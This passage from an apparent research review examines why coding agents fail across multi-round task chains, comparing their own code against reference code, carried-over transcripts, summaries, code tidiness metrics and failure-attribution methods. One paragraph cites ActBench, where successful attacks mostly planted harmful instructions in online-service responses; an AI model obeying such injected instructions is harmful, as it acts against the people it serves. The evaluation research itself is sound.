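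The way Jin and colleagues selected the chains may exaggerate the overall drop. They kept only those in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code. This favours bugs that are easy to fix in the developers' version, some of which may be harder to fix in any other version.

### The same task from both kinds of code

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the branching test. It tested five coding systems, each with two models, on 100 chains of three changes from 50 Python projects. In rounds 2 and 3, each system attempted the task once from the developers' code and once from its own. Every round began in a fresh session, so only the code differed. In round 1, where both runs started from the same code, the runs that would later continue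 from their own code scored 1.8 points higher, which gives an idea of the noise.

Pan and colleagues then split the later rounds by whether the agent's code passed all the earlier tests when the round began.

| Later rounds | Number of pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from own code | Difference on the new task's tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
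| Own code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Own code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The 1.9% is low partly by definition when the agent's code already fails earlier tests, because the agent has to repair an old fault that nobody has told it about. The 7.6 points are better evidence of harm, since they concern only the new task. In one project, Claude Code had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. It dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. In the next round, it had to make a related part of the program accept strings. It copied its own faulty method and failed again. The same agent passed when it started from the developers' code.

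When their code passes the earlier tests, agents do no measurably worse on it than on a correct starting point. When Pan and colleagues also excluded rounds that the agent's earlier work had already solved or that they couldn't check, they ruled out a disadvantage of more than half a point in passing all the tests together. On the new task alone, the 95% interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points, so a small loss remains possible.

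The changes in this study are small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' version, and an agent inherits at most two of them. About a quarter of the later tasks don't depend on the earlier ones. In EvoCode-Bench, an agent may have written the entire program over ten rounds, so poor design has more chances to cause problems. Pan and colleagues found that the loss on new tasks grew from 4.0 points in round 2 to 7.2 in round 3, but these figures include code that fails earlier tests.

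### Can code that passes its tests still cause failures later?

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that agents did worse starting from their own code than from human code, even when their own code passed its tests. They took tasks from four existing benchmarks, removed the relevant function bodies and had an agent write them again. They kept the cases in which the agent's version passed all the existing tests but did not solve the original task. The agent then attempted that task twice, once from its own version and once from the human one.

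Four models did worse when starting from their own code than from human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points, and better in three. Over the 406 tasks that all four models attempted, the average loss works out to 5.5 points. In 454 cases, the model solved the task from only one of the two starting points, and in 64.3% of these it was the human-written code.

Differences in how the two versions handled errors and invalid input predicted which one would succeed, but the length and complexity of the rewritten code did not. For example, the agent's code might return an empty value where the human code stops with an error, and no existing test covers the difference. When the agent's version differed in this way, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. A language model that reviewed the failures traced about a fifth of them to such a difference.

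Some of these failures reflect the tests more than the agent's code. If nobody specified what should happen with invalid input, the agent's choice isn't wrong, but it can still fail the next task's tests, which come from developers who were working with the human version. The models may also have seen the human version in training. Pan and colleagues' study has both problems too, so these problems don't explain why it found a smaller loss.

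A more likely reason is how closely the two tasks overlap. Patel and colleagues had the agent rewrite functions chosen for their connection to the next task, but in Pan and colleagues' study, only 61% of the later tasks change a file that an earlier task changed. Patel and colleagues also discarded rewritten code that already solved the next task, which removes some of the cases where the agent's version was the better starting point. Pan and colleagues did the same, but it affected only ten of their rounds.

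### Newer models

More recent models still do much worse after a failed round. In the benchmark of Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of rounds but passed every round of a chain in only 18.5% of its attempts. Across nine models, agents passed 70.2% of rounds after a passed round and 14.1% after a failed one. As with the similar figures from *FeatureArc*, weak models and hard tasks explain some of this difference. Zeng and colleagues leave a reference-state test to future work, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference comes from the broken code.

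## Is it the code or the conversation carried over that does the harm?

The evidence so far suggests that the code does most of the harm. In the coding experiment that comes closest to varying the two separately, agents' success rate was 22 points lower when they worked on their own earlier code, and also keeping the conversation made almost no difference on average. But the chains in that experiment were short, and on simpler tasks a transcript full of mistakes does harm by itself.

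### What one round leaves for the next

Suppose an agent has just added the date filter to the order export. The next round starts from the files it wrote, including their structure and any faults. The environment may also contain leftovers, such as an installed package, a server that is still running or the output of old tests. (Old test output misled the SWE-STEPS agent that went back to an earlier pandas feature.) If the session continues, the model can also read the transcript or, once that gets too long, a summary of it. Any notes the agent kept on the project survive even when the session ends.

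Some failures come from state that the harness carries over between turns. Sobal and colleagues found that OpenHands raises an error when the agent sends the same message four times in a row. The error stays in the session, and every later request fails. With GLM-5, this ended 13 of 20 scenarios. A chain score counts these as failures to maintain the software, although neither the code nor anything the model read caused them.

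### Crossing the workspace with the transcript

To separate the two main causes, an evaluator would run the same round from four starting points: the agent's own workspace or the reference workspace, each with the agent's own transcript or a fresh one. Most reference-state tests use only two of the four. The one in EvoCode-Bench, for example, replaces the agent's code and drops its transcript, so the gap in results between its two starting points includes any harm from the transcript.

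Leaving out the round numbers, let $P(W, H)$ be the pass rate with workspace $W$ and transcript $H$. The usual gap then splits into an effect of the code and an effect of the transcript:

$$P(W^*, \varnothing) - P(W, H) = \underbrace{P(W^*, \varnothing) - P(W, \varnothing)}_{\text{code}} + \underbrace{P(W, \varnothing) - P(W, H)}_{\text{transcript}}$$

The chains of Jin and colleagues fill three of the four cells:

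| Bugs fixed | Fresh transcript | Own transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Reference code | 58.9% | Not tested |
| Own code | 36.5% | 36.9% |

The gap is 22.0 points. The code accounts for 22.4 of them and the transcript for −0.4, so the transcript helped very slightly.

The size of the code effect is less certain than these averages suggest. In an appendix, Jin and colleagues split the results by the dataset the bugs came from, and the gap is at most 10.8 points in each of the six groups, so the groups can't average to 22. The transcript makes little difference in either version of the results, at most 3 points in any group.

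GPT-5.5 was the exception, fixing 42.2% of bugs in fresh sessions and 46.8% with its transcript across three ways of managing long transcripts. There was no gain on the first bug in a chain, but a gain of 4 points on the second and nearly 10 on the third, as expected if the gain is real. It came entirely from two setups, one that summarises the history and one that hands file viewing and editing to helper agents. When the full history was kept, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with its transcript than in fresh sessions, as did four of the other six models.

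These transcripts were also short. Carrying over the full history raised the average length of the longest input in a chain from about 48,000 tokens (word fragments) to 64,000, and the models accept at least 200,000. The results could differ in a session of fifty rounds.

The empty cell is hard to fill because an agent given reference code and its own transcript would have a record of writing functions that no longer exist, and any drop in performance might come from that mismatch. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn of the reverse case, in which an evaluator corrects the errors in the transcript but leaves the damage in the environment. For example, the agent would read in the transcript that its filter includes 31 March, while the filter in the environment still excludes that date.

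One proposed method is to freeze the environment partway through a run, change one feature of the history, and let the agent continue. The evaluator can correct past errors, attribute the same text to someone else, substitute neutral text of the same length, or insert an error or a summary. For a coding chain, the simplest version would use rounds in which the agent's own code passes every test, and compare how the agent performs with the real transcript and with a neutral one. This comparison needs no reference solution.

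Freezing the environment requires saving the state of any random number generator as well as the files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each one several times and ran the same scripted actions. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state lacked the random number generator's position. The final grades were unaffected, and a comparison between two histories is still fair if both start from the same restored copy, though the result may not explain what happened in the original run.

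### Does untidy code cause later failures?

An agent's code can harm later work because it does the wrong thing, or because it does the right thing in a form that is hard to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures the second kind of harm. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 rounds called checkpoints. An agent writes a program from scratch in the first round and extends it in the 2 to 7 rounds that follow, for example by expanding a text search tool for Python files to handle six languages. The instructions specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the design. Every round begins with a fresh session and a fresh container, and only the working directory carries over, so the transcript can't contribute to any decline.

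They measure two aspects of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. For each function $f$,

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,\text{CC}(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_f \text{mass}(f)},$$

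where SLOC is the number of lines of source code and CC is cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function. Suppose the order program has an export function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, and four small functions with a complexity of 3 and 9 lines each. The export has a mass of 72 and the others 36 together, so erosion is 67%. If the export's complexity were 10, erosion would be zero. In a small program, the measure can thus jump after a minor edit.

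Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, each in a coding agent. No model solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, old and new, at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but at nearly half of those it failed at least one older test. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. It handled seven command-line options with seven copies of the same pair of branches.

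For comparison, they computed the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

A step is a checkpoint for agents and a sampled commit (a saved set of changes) for the human projects. The two aren't equivalent, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, whereas many of the human projects are large and mature. Orlanski and colleagues also drew some of the wasteful patterns from code that agents had written, which favours the humans. The finding that agent programs have higher levels is more convincing than the finding that those levels grow faster, since only 18 of the 473 human projects are as verbose as the average agent program.

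The results don't show that declining code quality made agents fail. The share of checkpoints at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem, but the later requests may be harder, and the benchmark has no reference-state test to check this. Erosion has almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and a weak one with the cost of the next round (0.167). Program length correlates more strongly with the pass rate (−0.212), but longer programs also tend to come later in a problem.

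Orlanski and colleagues also told three models to avoid untidy code. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 10.7% to 9.2%, and GPT-5.3 Codex's stayed at 11.2%. Cleaner code didn't raise these agents' pass rates. However, the prompt also discouraged unusual defensive checks, and some of the hidden tests cover error handling, so losing those checks may have offset any gains from better structure.

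Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, test this more directly by changing a program's tidiness while keeping its behaviour fixed. They had agents make messy versions of three clean projects and clean versions of three messy ones, with tests to confirm that the two versions of each project behaved alike. They then wrote 33 tasks, mostly involving the code that differed most between versions, and ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times per task on each version. The pass rate didn't change, but on the clean versions the agent used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and made 34% fewer returns to files it had already edited.

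Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness and would have preferred to see cleaner code raise the pass rate, but they found no such effect. However, the contrast was weak in the three projects that agents cleaned up, where complexity per line differed by only 5 to 10% between the copies. The study also covers only single tasks with one model, and untidiness might matter more after ten rounds.

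Wrong or missing behaviour has a much clearer effect. Jin and colleagues looked at later bugs that agents fixed when they started from reference code but not when they started from their own. Where the failure could be traced to a file involved in both the earlier and the later fix, the agent had usually changed too little in the earlier round. This was about nine times as common as changing too much. In one chain, DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to the second bug by writing a script that reproduced it, but never edited the faulty file. The third bug was in the same file, and the agent's fix failed because the second bug was still there. Patel and colleagues likewise could predict later failures from how the code behaved, but not from its complexity.

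### Do models make more mistakes after seeing their own?

The best-controlled experiment on the effect of the conversation carried over involves no coding. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user named a word and the model added that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

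Some of this decline is errors compounding across turns, but accuracy on individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake doesn't automatically make later turns wrong. That leaves two possible explanations for the drop in per-turn accuracy, which are that the transcript is getting long or that the model may be imitating its own errors.

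To separate the effect of a long transcript from the effect of errors in it, researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start because of the transcript's length. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further although the length stayed the same, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Using a larger model reduced only the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse as the errors increased.

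The Qwen3 reasoning models behaved differently with thinking switched on. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by trial and error makes models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that the models start afresh each turn because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the transcript. If the second explanation is right, earlier mistakes might reduce the models' accuracy in a coding harness that keeps their reasoning.

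In the running-total task, the last total is the only useful part of the history, and accuracy improved when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns. Removing earlier turns from a coding transcript could also remove the user's instructions and what the agent has learned about the project. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agents on more realistic tasks, and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because an agent that repeats a mistake may just be facing a problem it can't solve.

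Later work gives mixed evidence on whether keeping earlier errors in the conversation does harm. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent that retries a task with its failed attempt still in view, and estimates that the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high as in a clean context. Agents only retry tasks they have failed, though, so this estimate may partly reflect harder tasks. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents that had recovered from one error and later made another. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as the first and 47.5% of those of a different type. Seeing a mistake and its correction may therefore help, although error types that are easy to recover from will also be overrepresented among the repeats.

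Models may also be more likely to correct a mistake that doesn't appear to be their own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment on maths and logic problems by Chen and colleagues (2026), which placed the same wrong claims either in the model's own earlier reasoning or in a message from the user, a tool or a memory store. The models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they weren't in the model's own reasoning. If this holds for code, an agent might find a fault more easily in a fresh session, where nothing marks the code as its own.

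### Fresh sessions

A fresh session removes the agent's old mistakes along with everything it learned from them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small models repeat a call they have just seen fail, raises this objection to clearing the context. In the chat experiments, failed attempts left in the context probably hurt GPT-4o's performance in RECAP, but models wrote worse code when Li and colleagues blanked out the models' earlier replies.

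Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tried the remedy on real code, running a small coding agent on 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a run broke down because the agent could no longer follow the harness's protocol, they discarded the conversation, kept the edited files unchanged and supplied a short, automatically generated summary of the state. The agent could then continue, but it didn't solve more issues. The experiment is small and covers only single tasks, but its result is consistent with the own-code row of Jin and colleagues' table, where a fresh transcript also made almost no difference.

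### Summaries

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, made a similar comparison for summaries. Their agent, running on MiniMax-M3, carries out tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that it controls through software calls. At 590 points where the harness had replaced part of the history with a summary, they restored the state of the apps and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with either the original history or the summary. With the summary, the first action failed about one extra time in every nine continuations. From the second action on, the agent also repeated more calls it had already made.

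Overall success fell as the space for history shrank, and results became less consistent, with more tasks solved in only one of two runs. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found the same loss of reliability with GPT-5.6 Luna, and traced the severe damage to a small number of summaries, while most summaries only added a few steps to the agent's work.

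Min and colleagues also tried deleting the oldest messages. This worked as well as summarising or slightly better, except when the space for context was smallest, where summarising scored 72.8% and deletion 42.2%. Deletion does little harm in AppWorld because the agent can look up the state of the apps again. A coding agent can also reread its files, but it can't recover a deleted instruction that the user gave only in the conversation and that it hasn't carried out yet.

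Jin and colleagues conclude that summarising makes agents less robust on coding chains, because switching from reference code to the agents' own code cut success by 40% with summaries and 33% with the full history. But that comparison used a fresh session for each bug, so the summaries covered only the current bug. When the transcript carried over, so that a summary could replace earlier rounds, agents fixed 38.6% of bugs with summaries and 39.5% with the full history.

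Summarising can also fail for a mechanical reason unrelated to the summary's quality. In Sobal and colleagues' sessions, some models tried to call tools while OpenCode was compressing the transcript, and the harness stopped with an error. This ended 8 of 20 scenarios for Nemotron Super and 5 for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

### Project notes

Notes avoid some of these problems because they stay in the workspace, but they can go out of date. A note that the date filter works becomes misleading once someone changes the filter. *EA-Graph* (2026) tests this with sessions that differ only in the notes they receive. One group gets no notes, one gets ordinary prose notes, and one gets notes linked to fingerprints of the code they describe, so the system can detect when that code has changed. Both sets of notes start out complete and correct for all 96 behaviours, so the agent's skill at writing notes doesn't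 affect the comparison.

Even accurate notes don't guarantee that an agent will follow them. In StaminaBench, the workspace always contains a file with every rule needed to pass the tests, and agents still broke those rules. A common mistake was to accept empty values that the rules forbid. Sobal and colleagues suggest that agents attend less to the instructions as the transcript grows, but they didn't test this by shortening the transcript. Their results suggest another cause for many of the failures. Without test feedback, four of the seven models passed fewer than two rounds on average even in their best harness, so they were breaking the rules before the transcript had grown long.

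## When a chain fails, which round caused it?

A chain may first fail a test in a later round than the one that caused the failure. For example, a date filter that drops the last day of the month can pass the tests in its own round and cause a failure two rounds later. Cumulative tests show when the code first broke a tested requirement, but to find the cause, an evaluator often has to change part of the history and rerun the agent.

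Even within a single instruction, the first symptom of a mistake can appear many steps later. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of about step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. In one run, the agent's command to enter a project folder failed silently at step 2. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder and saw no error until step 23, when it tried to save its work to version control. The researchers chose the three points in each run in hindsight and didn't rerun the agents to check them.

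### A grid of tests and rounds

Suppose the order series has four rounds. Round 1 asks for the CSV export. Round 2 asks for a date filter, with an error message if the start date comes after the end date. In this version nobody notices the missing last day, so round 3 only changes the date format from 31/03/2026 to 2026-03-31. Round 4 asks for monthly sales totals. The agent continues after failures and never sees the test results. The evaluator runs the tests after every round (a dash means that the requirement doesn't exist yet):

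| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen list works | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Reversed date range gives an error message | – | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Filtered export writes 31/03/2026 (obsolete from round 3) | – | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Filtered export writes 2026-03-31 | – | – | Fail | Fail |
| March total includes an order from 14:20 on 31 March | – | – | – | Fail |

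The error message is a missed new requirement, because its test fails in the round that introduced the message and never passes afterward. The on-screen list is a regression. It worked until round 3, when the agent renamed the function that formats dates and overlooked that the list also uses it.

The date format is an obsolete behaviour left in place, since the agent changed it in the full export but not in the filtered one. The new test fails from the start, as it does for a missed requirement. The evaluator can tell the two failures apart only by continuing to run the old test, which the code still passes. Shen and colleagues replace old checks with new ones when a requirement changes, which is right for scoring, but an evaluator looking for causes would want to keep the old ones too.

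The March total also fails the first time its test runs, but the cause is a latent defect from round 2. The agent's code for the totals is correct but relies on the faulty filter. An evaluator who saved the workspace after each round can confirm this by testing the filter alone, with an order from 31 March, on the earlier versions. The test would fail from round 2 onwards. If it passed in rounds 2 and 3, the fault would have come from round 4.

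Under fail-stop scoring, the grid ends after round 2. The evaluator learns that the error message is missing, but nothing about the other faults, including the one the agent introduced into the filter in the same round. Fail-stop scoring therefore locates the first observed violation, which earlier faults can cause.

A poor early design, such as storing dates as text in round 1, doesn't show up in the grid, because the export is still correct. Whether it caused a failure in round 2 depends on what the agent would have done if it had stored the dates properly, and testing the existing code doesn't show that.

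### What EvoCode-Bench's labels describe

Shen and colleagues labelled the failures in their chains from the test results. For every round that ran and failed, they gave a language model the instructions, the test output, and excerpts from the tests and the reference solution. The model chose one main label and cited its evidence:

- *Missed active requirement*: the code lacks behaviour that the user has just asked for or still wants.
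- *Regression*: a later edit broke behaviour from an earlier round.
- *Stale superseded behaviour*: the user replaced a behaviour, but the code still shows the old one.
- *Environment or tooling failure*: the program doesn't build or start, so the tests can't exercise it.
- *Context loss*: the agent ignored earlier files or corrections, and a missed requirement doesn't explain the failure better.

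The percentages leave out failures for which the model gave no explanation or an uncertain one. They vary with the type of change requested in a round. An extension adds something, a correction adjusts existing behaviour, and a conflict overturns an earlier assumption.

| Main label | Extension | Correction | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed requirement | 90.1% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| Regression | 2.4% | 11.2% | 6.4% |
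| Stale behaviour | – | – | 14.9% |
| Environment or tooling | 6.5% | Not given | 6.4% |

Stale behaviour appears only under conflicts because its definition requires a conflict. The conflict figures are rough, since they are consistent with a total of only 47 failures, 7 of them for stale behaviour.

Strong and weak agents both fail mostly by missing requirements, which account for 87 to 90% of failures in each of the top, middle and bottom groups. The differences that Shen and colleagues point to in the remaining failures rest on few cases. Regressions peak at 35% for the top group in round 2, which is 6 of 17 failures, and stale behaviour reaches 23% for the middle group in round 5, which is 5 of 22.

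The chains also stop weak agents before they can make the later kinds of mistake. In the bottom group, 57% of failures came in the first fifth of a chain's rounds, compared with 14% in the top group. These figures, like Shen and colleagues' count of failed rounds, probably include some attempts more than once. An agent that fails in round 1 has had no chance to break an earlier feature or leave old behaviour in place. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect. A fairer comparison would start every agent from reference code in the later rounds and count each kind of failure per round attempted.

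The authors reviewed every label from the chains by hand against the test output and the agent's record. For the reference-state tests, they independently labelled 50 failures, spread evenly over the labels and the groups of agents, and agreed with the model on all 50. This is good evidence that the labels correctly describe what went wrong in the failed round.

Some of the 87 to 90% may have begun in earlier rounds. Latent defects have no label of their own, so the figure isn't evidence of where a fault began. In the order example, the agent made the mistake in round 2, but it would count as a missed requirement in round 4, because the March total is behaviour that the user has asked for and the code lacks. A filter that failed because of how the agent had stored the dates would get the same label.

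The mix of labels also depends on what a benchmark contains. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a collection of safety tests for agents. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the harmful instruction had reached the agent in a response from an online service. This mostly reflects the benchmark's design rather than a weakness of the agents, because 84.6% of the tasks deliver the attack that way. Similarly, a coding benchmark that mostly asks for new features will mostly produce failures labeled as missed requirements.

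### Replacing the agent's earlier work

An evaluator can test for a cause by replacing part of the agent's work with correct code. Suppose a chain fails in round $m$. The evaluator restores the reference workspace through round $j$, lets the agent do rounds $j+1$ to $m$, and repeats this several times. The agent has to continue after any failed round, or it may never reach round $m$. Let $q_j$ be the share of these runs that pass round $m$. With $j = 0$ the agent does everything itself, and with $j = m-1$ the procedure is a reference-state test. The rise from $q_{j-1}$ to $q_j$ is round $j$'s share of the failures, and the shares add up to the total failure rate:

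$$1 - q_0 = \underbrace{(1 - q_{m-1})}_{\text{round } m} + \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} \underbrace{(q_j - q_{j-1})}_{\text{round } j}$$

For the order series, suppose that passing round 4 means passing the tests for the monthly totals, and that the runs give these results:

| Reference code covers | Agent does | Runs that pass round 4 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rounds 1–4 | 30% | |
| Round 1 | Rounds 2–4 | 35% | 5 points |
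| Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 3–4 | 75% | 40 points |
| Rounds 1–3 | Round 4 | 80% | 5 points |

The agent fails 70% of the time when it completes every round itself. Round 2 accounts for 40 of those 70 percentage points, as one would expect if the agent often gets the filter wrong. Round 4 accounts for 20, because the agent fails 20% of the time even when all the earlier code is correct.

These shares describe what usually goes wrong for this agent. To explain a particular attempt, the evaluator can rerun the agent from the workspaces saved during that attempt. If 7 of 20 continuations from the workspace saved after round 1 pass round 4, but only 1 of 20 from the one saved after round 2 does, the damage happened in round 2. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does something similar for single steps, having the agent choose a step again and measuring how much the outcomes shift. The approach needs no reference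 solution, but the paper validates it only on synthetic examples.

Replacement takes many runs. With 20 runs from each starting point, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two of these success rates is nearly 30 points. That is small enough to detect the 40-point rise but far too large to detect the 5-point ones. Measuring those to within 5 points would take almost 700 runs per starting point. Running once from every starting point takes 10 rounds for a four-round chain and 55 for a ten-round chain.

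Testing a step by replacing it also needs a control, because an agent that tries again may succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If the agent would succeed in 10% of reruns anyway, trying five replacements would count 41% of harmless steps as responsible ($1 - 0.9^5$). *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) subtracts the effect of luck. It restores the state before a chosen step, inserts a corrected action and lets the agent continue five times, then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. In a coding chain, the equivalent control is to let the agent continue again from its own saved workspace.

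The shares depend on the order in which rounds are replaced, and this method always starts with the earliest. Suppose the totals are correct only after replacing both the date storage from round 1 and the filter from round 2. Replacing round 1 alone changes nothing, so round 2 gets the whole share. If replacing either one were enough, round 1 would get the whole share. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over every order and would give each round half in both cases. *Causal Agent Replay* estimates it for steps that interact. In a coding chain, an evaluator can't run most of those orders, because the reference solution for round 2 is a set of edits to the reference code from round 1 and may not fit the agent's code.

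Reference code can also raise the success rate when the agent made no mistake. For EvoCode-Bench, engineers wrote each series of instructions together with its solutions, so they could choose a design in round 1 that suits round 10. A higher success rate then shows only that the reference code was a better starting point, and the agent's code may still have been a reasonable answer to the instructions it had seen so far.

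In the largest application to coding chains, Jin and colleagues reran each failure once, starting from correct code. Under the default way of managing transcripts, agents had failed to fix 663 second and third bugs when working on top of their own code. Starting from correct code, the same agents fixed 318 of these (48%), including 43% of the second bugs and 52% of the third. For a second bug, only one earlier fix could be at fault, so the rerun also identifies the round. For a third bug, either earlier fix could be at fault, and the researchers would have had to replace the first fix alone to learn more.

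In 40% of the 318 cases, the agent had broken a test that used to pass. The same agent passed the latest round when the earlier code was correct, but the test results alone make the regression look as if it began in that round. In one example, an agent fixing a bug in the hardware design tool Amaranth rewrote three unrelated files. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed.

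Luck probably explains few of the 318 cases. If it explained many, agents would also have fixed many bugs only when they started from their own code. There can't have been many such reversals, because the success rate on second bugs was 25 points lower on the agents' own code, which is about the gap that the 43% alone would produce. The published success rates imply about 900 failures on second and third bugs, so the count of 663 seems to leave some out, although the share would be similar.

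### Can a language model find the cause by reading the record?

Reading the record is much cheaper than rerunning the agent, and most studies of agent failures rely on it. For instance, a model labeled the failed SWE-STEPS pull requests by reading records. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 studies of agent failures. One model found only one study that restored a saved state and let the same agent continue, and the other found three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a reader of the record can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run.

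Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task that much of the later work follows. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by systems of cooperating agents, mostly on questions that require searching the web or reading files. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and when there are several, they choose the earliest. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs to find the agent and the step at fault, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their annotations. They didn't rerun the systems with the error corrected, so the labels are judgements about what would have happened.

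With the best method for each task, GPT-4o identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Picking a step at random would be right 11.6% of the time, averaged the same way. Step accuracy fell to nearly zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better than GPT-4o. Although the methods were often wrong about single cases, all of them correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors overall in the one hand-built system.

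For coding agents, accuracy in finding the step that caused a failure has since reached about 50%. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected 102 failed runs on real software projects, averaging 52 steps each. Two annotators marked the earliest decisive step in each run. The system hides tool output that is unlikely to matter, forms a first guess from the failed test, and lets the model open the hidden parts when it needs them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it identified the exact step in 52.0% of cases, compared with 12 to 30% for five earlier methods using the same model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reached 55.9%, or 70.6% if an answer within three steps counts as correct.

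Showing the system a correct patch as well did not improve accuracy, which was 49.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the patch draws attention to the code edits and away from earlier planning mistakes. A poor early design in a chain could be hard to spot for the same reason.

The 102 failures are also unusually clear cases. Wang and colleagues kept only runs with exactly one failing test, which removed 262 of the last 364 candidates, whereas a failed round in a chain can break many tests at once. They checked their labels better than most by correcting the marked step in 30 runs and letting the agent continue, and all 30 runs then succeeded. But they didn't compare this with letting the agent continue uncorrected or with correcting other steps, so the check doesn't show that the marked step was the earliest one that mattered.

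For systems of several agents, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible and 50.0% in identifying the step, also by narrowing down what the model reads. Such scores can overstate a model's ability to analyze a failure, because the faulty step can often be guessed from its position. Canale and Soulis cite a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step is right 67 to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) likewise found that simple predictors that never compare steps could match or beat GPT-4.1. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports only the gain over a guess based on position.

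Some newer benchmarks establish the cause of a failure by experiment. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro inserts one error into a successful run and keeps the run only if it then fails. This has produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, but the inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those agents make themselves.

ReplayRCA scores a diagnosis by whether it rescues the failed run, since it has no answer key. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each, from a simulated back office of an online shop. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 points by replacing a single action in each run, although none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model. Forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so guessing by position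 works poorly here. A late repair earns as much credit as removing the original mistake, so a high score shows that a model can save the run, but not necessarily that it found the original mistake.

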